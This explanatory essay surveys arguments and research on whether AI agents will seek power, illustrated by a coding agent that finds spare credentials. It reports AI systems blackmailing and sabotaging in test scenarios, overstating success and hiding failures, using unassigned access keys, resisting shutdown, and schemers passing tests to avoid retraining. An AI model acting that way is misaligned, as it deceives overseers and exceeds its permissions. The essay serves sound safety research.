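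People with such gaps could fall victim to a money pump. Someone who has the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. They would be a dollar worse off, although neither swap went against their preferences. They can avoid this by never choosing an option that they like less than one they have already turned down. Once they had given up the egg, they would refuse to take it back minus a dollar. Thornley shows that this rule never makes them act against a preference, as long as they know which trades are coming, can reason backwards from later choices, and have transitive strict preferences (if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z).

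Agents with incomplete preferences may find it hard to keep those preferences transitive. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that they will violate transitivity under any plausible decision theory on which they don't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. That would expose them to a more serious money pump. Bales also suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model behaviour, whereas Thornley is asking how AI systems will actually decide. I would therefore put less weight on incomplete preferences than on continuity as an objection to the coherence argument.

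If AI systems can keep such preferences, though, their behavior could be hard to predict. The coding agent might have a gap between a quick repair on twenty-one machines and a slower repair on its own machine, preferring neither. It might still prefer neither if the quick repair took ten minutes less.

### Knowing which goals are likely

Bales argues, for the same reason as Shah, that even if a system did maximise expected utility, we couldn't predict its behaviour from that alone. We would also have to assume something about its utility function.

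Bales suggests that we might expect AI systems to have fairly simple utility functions, or that we might learn about their likely goals from current training techniques. But once we know which goals a system is likely to have, expected utility theory may add little to the prediction.

Ngo makes a similar objection to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we predict systems by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. The proposal works only if we already know which goals are likely. We expect someone running towards a bus stop to get on the bus, because we know why people usually run there. We know much less about what a huge neural network would pursue. In the coding agent's case, we know what the engineer asked for, but not whether the agent is trying to do what the engineer meant, or how much else it would disregard to finish the repair.

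### What follows from an unknown goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we could predict about an agent that maximises expected utility if we knew nothing about its goal. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. He then compares the agent's options by the range of outcome probabilities it could bring about after choosing each one.

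If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If the option also lets the agent do better whatever its goal is, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this second condition. If the twenty machines would help with anything the agent might want, and using them had no downside, we could predict that the agent would start them even without knowing the agent's goal ourselves.

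Real options usually involve trade-offs, however. If the agent starts the machines, it can no longer finish the night without having used them. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two buttons. "Exclude" lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. "Favour" lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The agent's expected utility depends on its goal:

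| Goal | Exclude | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy will press "exclude", while one whose goal is hard to satisfy will press "favour". We can't say which button a random agent is more likely to press unless we know which kind of goal is more common.

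Tarsney thinks we can predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-total power. Almost any such agent would want that power, unless the costs were very high or its prospects were already very good. So it is too strong to say that nothing follows without knowing the goal. But his results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which Bales and Thornley doubt.

### Usefulness and pursuit

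Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal realization:** some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

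Bostrom infers that agents will pursue something from the fact that it would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he wants his monthly pay, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people seek regular pay, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

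An AI system may not share Thorstad's scruples, but he argues that language models show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because models may not do what they say they would. But Thorstad's main argument doesn't require AI systems to have good values. To predict catastrophic power-seeking, we need evidence that their other values are absent or too weak to stop them, and the fact that power is useful isn't evidence of that.

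The twenty machines would help the coding agent repair the software. Whether it starts them also depends on how much it cares about staying within its assigned resources. The agent would need a much stronger motive to lock the engineers out of the company's account so that they couldn't stop it.

### The prediction for the coding agent

On this view, we can't predict whether the coding agent will start the machines if we know only that it is competent. It might start them to finish sooner, leave them alone because it cares about permission, or never consider using them.

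The agent may still be unsafe. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah says a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. He recommends looking for alternatives that are also efficient, such as systems that follow instructions with common sense, or services that each work for a limited time.

The company still has to decide whether to leave the credentials where the agent can find them, and for that it needs evidence about this particular kind of agent. Thorstad thinks we can't say much about how an agent will behave without making assumptions about what it can learn and the environment its developers train it in.

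## The view that training predicts behaviour better than goals do

A coding agent's developers know how it was trained, not just that it is competent. They chose the text it learned from, the tasks it practised on and the graders that scored its attempts. Some researchers think we can predict more from this history than from arguments about what agents with goals would do. Two approaches do this without assuming that the system has an explicit objective. One, from the safety group Redwood Research, is to ask which habits of thought a given training process would strengthen. The other, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is to ask what sort of character a language model has learned to play.

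### Patterns that lead to their own reinforcement

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI system's decisions as the joint result of many cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the system that affects its actions, such as one that makes a coding agent run the tests after every edit. A pattern's influence is how differently the system would act without it, which researchers could in principle measure by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the system's actions change. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind high-scoring actions, so the most influential patterns after training should be those whose effects on behaviour led to their own reinforcement.

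Turner had made a similar argument about reward. Mallen and Shlegeris add a way to compare candidate patterns. Their causal diagram runs from an agent's actions, through its reward, to a pattern's influence in deployment, when people use the agent for real work. In their main example, the reward for a coding task is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from another model. They ask how much the actions a pattern favours would raise this total.

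Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions seem likely to bring about a certain result. The result could be a high reward, long-term power, or just a closing bracket after every opening one. A motivation is an as-if goal, because they don't assume that any part of the network stores it. They accept that any behaviour could be described by some set of motivations, since the result could be the action that the system takes. Shah made the same point about utility functions. However, Mallen and Shlegeris don't consider all these motivations equally likely, and they count it against a motivation if an agent with it would have scored badly in training.

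Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent tries to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can edit the file, editing it gains nothing in training, because the training algorithm uses the original figure. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will then strengthen the motivation.

### Different motivations with the same score

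Several very different agents could get the highest possible score. A reward-seeker wants the score itself. A schemer wants something it can get only after training, such as a future with more paperclips, and scores well so that it will still have influence then. A kludge is a mixture of narrower habits that together earn that score, such as passing the correct tests, cheating on the faulty ones and pleasing the model that gives the other part of the score. An agent that did exactly what its developers intended would score lower than any of these if the grading had flaws, because it wouldn't cheat on the faulty tests.

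These models could behave very differently in deployment. The schemer would try to gain power, because instrumental convergence applies to it in full. The reward-seeker would probably keep acting as though someone were scoring it. Mallen and Shlegeris find kludges the hardest to generalise about. Some would behave much as they did in training, while others contain goals that would lead them to take over if they could.

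Kludges, which are agents made of narrow habits, have a disadvantage when training is varied. They may have no habit that suits a new kind of task, while a reward-seeker can work out what will score well. Training on each such task therefore strengthens general motivations. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, one habit for each might be enough.

### An example with invented numbers

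Suppose three patterns compete for influence over a coding agent, with starting weights of 6, 3 and 1. "Stay within the task" leads the agent to use only what the engineer has assigned. "Use what worked before" leads it to follow a set of habits, including using any credentials it finds. "Seek reward" leads it to do whatever the grader is likely to score highly.

Staying within the task earns full marks on 90 per cent of the training tasks. On the rest, the tests pass only if the agent uses something nobody assigned to it, and the grader doesn't notice. The other two patterns earn full marks on every task. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's weight by the share of tasks f on which it earns full marks, then:

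weight after n rounds = starting weight × fⁿ

Dividing each weight by the total gives the pattern's share of influence:

| Pattern | Start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the task | 60% | 34% | 0.8% |
| Use what worked before | 30% | 49% | 74% |
| Seek reward | 10% | 16% | 25% |

The pattern of staying within the task loses its lead by the seventh round and has almost no influence by the fiftieth. The ratio between the other two patterns stays at 3 to 1, and a thousand more rounds wouldn't change it. Training removes the pattern that fits less well, but it can't separate patterns that fit equally well, so the outcome depends on their starting weights. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which two hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well keep their prior odds.

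The result after ten rounds may be closer to what happens in practice. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have increased their reward, so they stay closer to how they were before reinforcement learning. A pattern with an imperfect score can then keep a lot of influence.

To separate the two patterns that fit, developers need a task on which the patterns lead to different actions. They could credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could retrain it. But a schemer would refuse if it realised that accepting might prevent its deployment. Developers who keep testing and retraining may therefore end up with either the agent they intended or a schemer capable enough to pass the tests.

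### What sets the starting weights

Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations that point in different directions. A single general motivation may take fewer of the network's weights to represent than many narrow ones. Schemers could have any of a huge number of long-term goals, so there are more possible schemers than reward-seekers. But a schemer has to work out each time that scoring well serves its goal, and training may favour agents that skip this step. One commenter objects that the number of possible schemers is not evidence unless we also know which of them neural networks tend to learn. This objection is right, and it also applies to simplicity, since a motivation that is simple to describe in English may not be simple for a network to represent.

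*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which such a preference decided between two goals. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" would have scored well in training, and nobody had a theory that predicted which one the network would learn.

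The forecast, part of the AI 2027 project, concerned an imagined AI system able to do the work of human research engineers. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in its behaviour. For a goal of getting reinforcement, their estimates were 50, 5 and 20 per cent. For goals that had only correlated with reward in training, including resources and power, they were 50, 80 and 50 per cent. All three were considering the same description of the training process, so their tenfold disagreement about reinforcement suggests that knowing how a system is trained still leaves much uncertainty about which goals will shape its behaviour.

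Kokotajlo also explains how acquiring resources could become a goal in itself. An agent might at first acquire resources because it has worked out that they will help with its task. This reasoning takes time and nearly always leads to the same conclusion, so training gradually removes it. The agent then acquires resources without considering whether the task needs them.

### Reflection and later change

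The selection model also leaves out changes that don't come from reinforcement. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Mallen and Shlegeris, expects reflection to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. An agent that thinks about its own aims might revise them in ways that no grader rewarded. Mallen has since agreed that reflection and deliberation may be the dominant influence, and wishes the original essay had made the omission clearer. He compares this to culture, which explains much of what people want that natural selection in our ancestors' environment does not. He also expects AI motivations to change during deployment, particularly once systems have better memories and can communicate with one another.

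The order of training may also matter. If the grader catches an agent cheating a few times early on, the agent may never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. The invented example leaves this out, because it multiplies each weight by a fixed factor, regardless of how training has gone so far.

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The method could show developers why a trait is spreading while they can still change the training. It would help less with a trait that never appears during training.

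### Predicting from character

Language models learn to predict text that is full of people with beliefs and desires. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants. Marks and colleagues argue that this first stage of training, pre-training, teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

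Proponents of this view predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This explains why models that researchers trained to put security flaws in code also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, because the Assistant was now following instructions.

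The selection model would not obviously predict this, since the training reinforces the same code in both cases. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German.

A model might also seek power because it is imitating a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding a "secret goal", and the model continued it with "making paperclips". They think it very unlikely that any later training encouraged this goal. Stories about AI takeover often mention it, so the model probably took it from them. Similarly, an agent might resist being shut down because AI systems in fiction do, without having worked out that staying on would help with anything.

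Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The network might only simulate the character, or it might have its own aims and play the Assistant to achieve them. Their evidence fits the first, simpler possibility well, but a network with its own aims would behave in much the same way if it played the Assistant skilfully enough.

### How training carries over to new situations

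To use either approach, we have to know how far the effects of training extend beyond the training tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

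They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The assistant had no tools and no dilemma of its own, so these examples were much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, a model was trained on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which states how Claude should behave and why. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

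Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to this gap. They think that models acting as agents fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits both this explanation and the persona account.

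These results support the view that training shapes behaviour in new situations, but they also show how hard it is to predict the effect from a list of training tasks. Training on near-copies of the test had less effect than training on advice about other people's problems. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found something similar at Google DeepMind when they tried to eliminate unwanted behaviours, including blackmail in a contrived scenario, by removing training examples. Deleting some small sets of prompts made no difference, but keeping those prompts and having another model write the responses got rid of the behaviour. Engels and Nanda had access to all the training examples and still couldn't identify what in them caused it.

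Training methods developed for a known problem can also work on tests and models they weren't developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The training methods succeeded on problems that public benchmarks can already measure, while Lindsey's team has had to investigate the causes of some misbehaviour after it happened.

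### Harm without a search for a goal

In 2020, Matthew Barnett argued that a system can be competent and harmful in a new situation even if, unlike the optimizers Hubinger and colleagues describe, it doesn't search internally for plans that serve an objective. It may have learned skills and rules about when to use each one. If a rule that worked in training applies a skill in the wrong circumstances, the system can do damage skilfully without aiming to. For example, a coding agent that learned to clear disk space whenever a program runs out of room could efficiently find and delete the backups on a company's live servers.

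Ruling out an internal goal would therefore not make a system safe, though a system without one would not necessarily seek power as a schemer would. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes how flexibly a system gets past obstacles from how consistently it is directed towards the same things. A rat trained to walk three steps to press a lever for food will walk six if someone moves the lever further away. The essay expects AI agents to be directed and flexible in this way within a given context, such as helping a particular user. It argues that familiar stories of takeover also require training to produce preferences about outcomes that persist across contexts and beyond the current task, and plans to achieve those outcomes. A system that relies on learned skills and rules could cause a serious accident without such preferences or plans, but it would be less likely to sustain a long effort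 to take control, because nothing would keep directing it towards that end.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes a milder problem that may have a similar cause. It draws mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long tasks that were hard to check. The models tended to stop early, claim to have finished and play down their mistakes. In one case, a script for setting up new machines reported a failure, but the model told the user the job was done. When the user asked, the model turned out to know about the failure. On some kinds of very difficult task, the models cheated more than half the time.

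The essay calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to look as though it has performed well. It suggests that graders had rewarded convincing work on tasks they couldn't check properly. The author also suspects that a messy mix of habits explains more of the behaviour than a single consistent aim. These are informed guesses, and the author gave a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be much less serious within a year. On this view, though, someone who knew only that graders found certain tasks hard to check could have predicted that models would oversell their work on those tasks.

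### The prediction for the coding agent

The agent will probably start the twenty machines if using whatever access it found usually raised its score in training and graders didn't penalise this. If training never presented that choice, the agent will do whatever fits the character it has learned. There is some evidence that agents do learn to use whatever access they find. Redwood Research notes that models working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, change settings or cross security boundaries. The Redwood author had seen this only occasionally, but Anthropic's reports on its own models also describe it.

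If the agent started the machines, we would learn little about whether it wants power in general. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish gathering resources to get a good score from seeking long-term power. Training can strengthen the first as a habit specific to coding tasks. An agent with only this habit would use the machines to test its repairs, but would have no reason to hide the credentials for later or to interfere with an engineer who came to switch it off. A schemer might do both, or might leave the machines alone for now to avoid suspicion.

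The company that runs the agent usually can't see how it was scored in training. But the agent's developers can search their training records for tasks in which it found spare credentials, and check how it was scored when it used them.

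## Whether power-seeking theorems need a utility function

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power under most possible goals. The best-known early theorem is about agents that maximise a reward function, so it doesn't obviously apply to a coding agent that may not have one. A later theorem doesn't need a utility function. It covers any decision procedure whose choices change in a certain way when its inputs are rearranged. But the theorem works by counting possible inputs, and developers don't choose inputs at random, so it is less clear what the count implies about the systems they train.

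### The theorem for optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy maximizes total reward over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

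They define the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

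The main results compare the options that different actions leave open. Suppose going right leaves open a copy of every option that going left does, with the same pattern of moves between different states, and perhaps other options too. If a reward function makes going left optimal, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a reward function that makes going right optimal. Each reward function that favors left is therefore matched with one that favors right, so going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

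Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid such a state if it can reach several others and stay in them. In Pac-Man, moving into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while moving away keeps thousands of long-run outcomes reachable. For most reward functions on the game's states, such an agent will therefore stay alive, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's usual score.

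The theorem covers only where such agents end up. A robot will tend not to stay in one particular spot forever, but it may well pass through that spot. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which a state counts as more powerful because a few reward functions gain a great deal there and raise the average, even though moving there is a detour for most reward functions.

Richard Ngo objected that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and he compared it to a cheat sheet rather than a skill. For example, studying Shannon's imaginary dictionary of chess positions would tell us little about how chess programs with limited computing power choose their moves.

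### Counting without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. They simplify Pac-Man to a choice between three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats an apple, or he eats a cherry. Suppose a program gives one ending a utility of 10, another 5 and the third 0, and then picks the highest. There are six ways to assign the numbers:

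| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survival (apple) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survival (apple) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survival (cherry) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survival (cherry) |

Of the six assignments, two favour death and four favour survival. The six form an orbit, which is the set of all assignments one can get by rearranging the values in any one of them. If an assignment favours death, swapping the ghost's value with the apple's gives one that favours survival, and swapping it with the cherry's gives another.

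The general theorem replaces the utilities with any setting that affects how a procedure chooses. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. A setting favours B if it makes the procedure more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

- Each rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
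- The new settings are ones the procedure can actually take.
- No two of the rearrangements ever produce the same new setting.

The theorem is that in every orbit:

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof works by counting settings. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Applying one rearrangement to all of them gives k different settings, because two different lists stay different when we rearrange them in the same way. All k of the new settings favour B. The n rearrangements give n groups of k settings, and the groups don't overlap, so at least n × k settings favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, so at least four settings must favour survival, and exactly four do.

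This proof doesn't require a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6, in whole numbers, that chooses death if the setting is 1 and survival otherwise. Changing the setting from 1 to any other number switches the choice from death to survival, so the procedure is retargetable, and five of its six settings favour survival. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because changing its setting doesn't change its choice, so it isn't retargetable.

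### What the condition includes

A procedure that ignores its setting and picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies. It survives with probability 2/3 under every setting, so no setting favours death and none needs rearranging. A procedure that always eats the apple qualifies for the same reason, even though it can't be redirected. A procedure can therefore meet the condition without being flexible or aiming at anything, as long as it isn't fixed on the smaller set of outcomes.

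The system must still be able to reach the larger set of endings. The random procedure picks an ending and then brings it about, which takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A system that pressed buttons at random might never get past the ghost.

The prediction also depends on whether the settings determine the values of actions or of outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. If a procedure gives each of these five actions a value and picks the highest, four times as many settings make it choose another action as make it choose down. Most settings of this procedure will therefore kill the character if every action except going down is fatal. If a procedure instead gives values to the possible screens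 after 1,000 steps, most of its settings will keep the character alive and take it out of the first room, because far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it.

Shah's utility function for an arbitrary policy assigns values to actions rather than outcomes, and rearranging those values gives no general tendency to stay alive or gain resources. A coding agent with no explicit objective, made up of narrow habits, may be similar. Its developers could replace any of its habits, but there is no reason to think most replacements would lead it to start more machines. Turner and Tadepalli agree that a system that can be retargeted only over actions is less worrying, and add that it is also less useful.

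### Training as the decision procedure

Nobody enters a utility function into a language model, so we have to ask what would count as its settings. For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision procedure. Its setting is the reward function the developers use, and its output is a policy. On this account, the training process is retargetable and the policy it produces seeks power. The network itself needs no utility function, because the values that could be rearranged are in the reward function the developers supply.

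How retargetable a training process is depends on how capable it is. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects items such as keys and swords, and the first room contains a key but no sword. DQN, an early deep-learning method, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave that room, whatever rewards the items carry. Changing the rewards therefore can't redirect it to the other rooms. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trains a policy that stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for keys and swords will make it train one that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable methods to be more retargetable, and so to produce power-seeking policies under a larger share of reward functions. They present the extension to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

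Coding agents make this somewhat plausible. Developers can train the same model to write a game, speed up a database or repair a website by changing which results the grader rewards. If most of the results they could reward required extra machines, most graders would produce an agent that gets extra machines.

But "most" here covers every rearrangement of the rewards, including a grader that gives full marks for deleting the code. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier paper that their count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although developers try to specify good reward functions and some members are much more likely than others. They answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because a minority of settings can include nearly all the ones that developers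 use.

### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind try to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each training state was the best available. Rewards for states that never came up in training don't affect whether a reward function belongs to the set, so we can rearrange those rewards and stay within it.

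They then place the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Suppose that one of the states it could go on to is a state it can return to again and again. Let r(off) be the reward for being shut down, which the agent receives once, and r(on) the reward for each visit to the other state. Let V be the expected number of visits, discounted for delay. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so V is greater than 1 if the agent cares enough about the future. The argument has two steps:

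1. If shutting down is optimal, then r(off) ≥ V × r(on). Since V is greater than 1 and rewards are never negative, r(off) must be larger than r(on).
2. Now swap the two rewards. Continuing is worth at least V × r(off), which is more than r(off), while shutting down is worth only r(on). The agent should therefore continue.

Each such state allows another rearrangement, so with n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If the coding agent could return indefinitely to any of 20 activities, the share would be at least 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

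Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal in training; that goal is a random choice from the training-compatible set; there are finitely many states and actions; rewards are never negative; the agent gives enough weight to the future; and no state from training can be reached from the new state. The last assumption is unrealistic for a coding agent, which would meet familiar files and commands even while an engineer was trying to switch it off. A larger problem is the assumption that the learned goal is a random choice. Training can favour one goal over another that earns the same score, as it did when the maze network learned to go to the corner rather than the cheese. The result also doesn't cover systems that learn no goal, which are the hardest cases for this question.

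Turner has changed his mind about what the theorems show. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent, unless AI research changed course. He has since written that Ngo was right about optimal policies and that ignoring this was a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that "care about things", meaning that they choose actions for the number of diamonds or paperclips that would result. If so, the theorem does not require a utility function, but it is most useful when applied to systems that have something like one inside.

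### How far random utilities take us

Tarsney objects that these theorems assume too much about goals and environments, for example that the agent adds up rewards over time. His results allow any utility function over final outcomes. He draws that function at random, under three conditions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change the probability, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. His results still require a utility function, because they assume the agent maximises expected utility.

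For such an agent, he confirms that some familiar instrumental goals are convergent. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so only one set of probabilities over outcomes remains. If it had survived, it could have produced roughly the same probabilities by doing nothing, and probably others as well. Free information also leaves an agent's existing options open, since it can ignore what it learns and act as it would have otherwise. Agents may also take risks to gain power. If a position would let an agent do better whatever its goal, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

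A wider choice doesn't always attract more agents, however. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up and accept a single lottery, or go down and choose between two:

| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels X and Y, the "up" lottery becomes identical to the first "down" lottery, so going down offers everything that going up does and more. But Z has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to take the more powerful option if, after some such relabelling, that option improves on the other in every direction.

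Many pairs of options remain unranked, as the earlier example of the "exclude" and "favour" buttons showed. The results are most predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-total power. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to total control and pursuing power rules out other things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI agents will do in such a world. A company's coding agent with twenty spare machines is clearly in that position.

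Tarsney also points out that an agent might dislike seeking power as such. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so it may still favor power on balance. This reasoning seems right for a random agent, but it doesn't apply to one whose developers have trained it to stay within its permissions.

### Gallow's weaker biases

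Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from similar assumptions but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, so that each way the world might go has the same average value, independent of the others. He allows the agent to care about its actions as well as their results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to take time off to gather resources.

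In a single decision between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them acquires resources or keeps the agent alive. Gallow finds biases only when there are more options or later choices.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility, across the desires the agent might have, is proportional to:

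√(Σ P(w)²)

where P(w) is the probability that the act leads to world w. This equals 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. The expected utility of the certain act is therefore more likely to be very high or very low, which makes it more likely to be the best of three or more options. It isn't clear that this favours gaining power, since the results of new technology or greater intelligence are often hard to predict.

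Agents also have some bias towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it choose between two possible outcomes, while changing them leads to a single third outcome. If each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

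The third bias is closest to power-seeking. Suppose an agent can take the one prize available today or wait and choose from four others tomorrow. It will take today's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other four, so if each of the five is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait with probability 4/5. This agrees with the counts for Pac-Man, because waiting keeps more outcomes within reach.

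However, keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that has random desires and sticks to the plan it chooses will probably play.

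Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, a bias could make power-seeking more likely than each of a thousand alternatives and still leave it improbable. He therefore thinks his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. He concludes that we need to study which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

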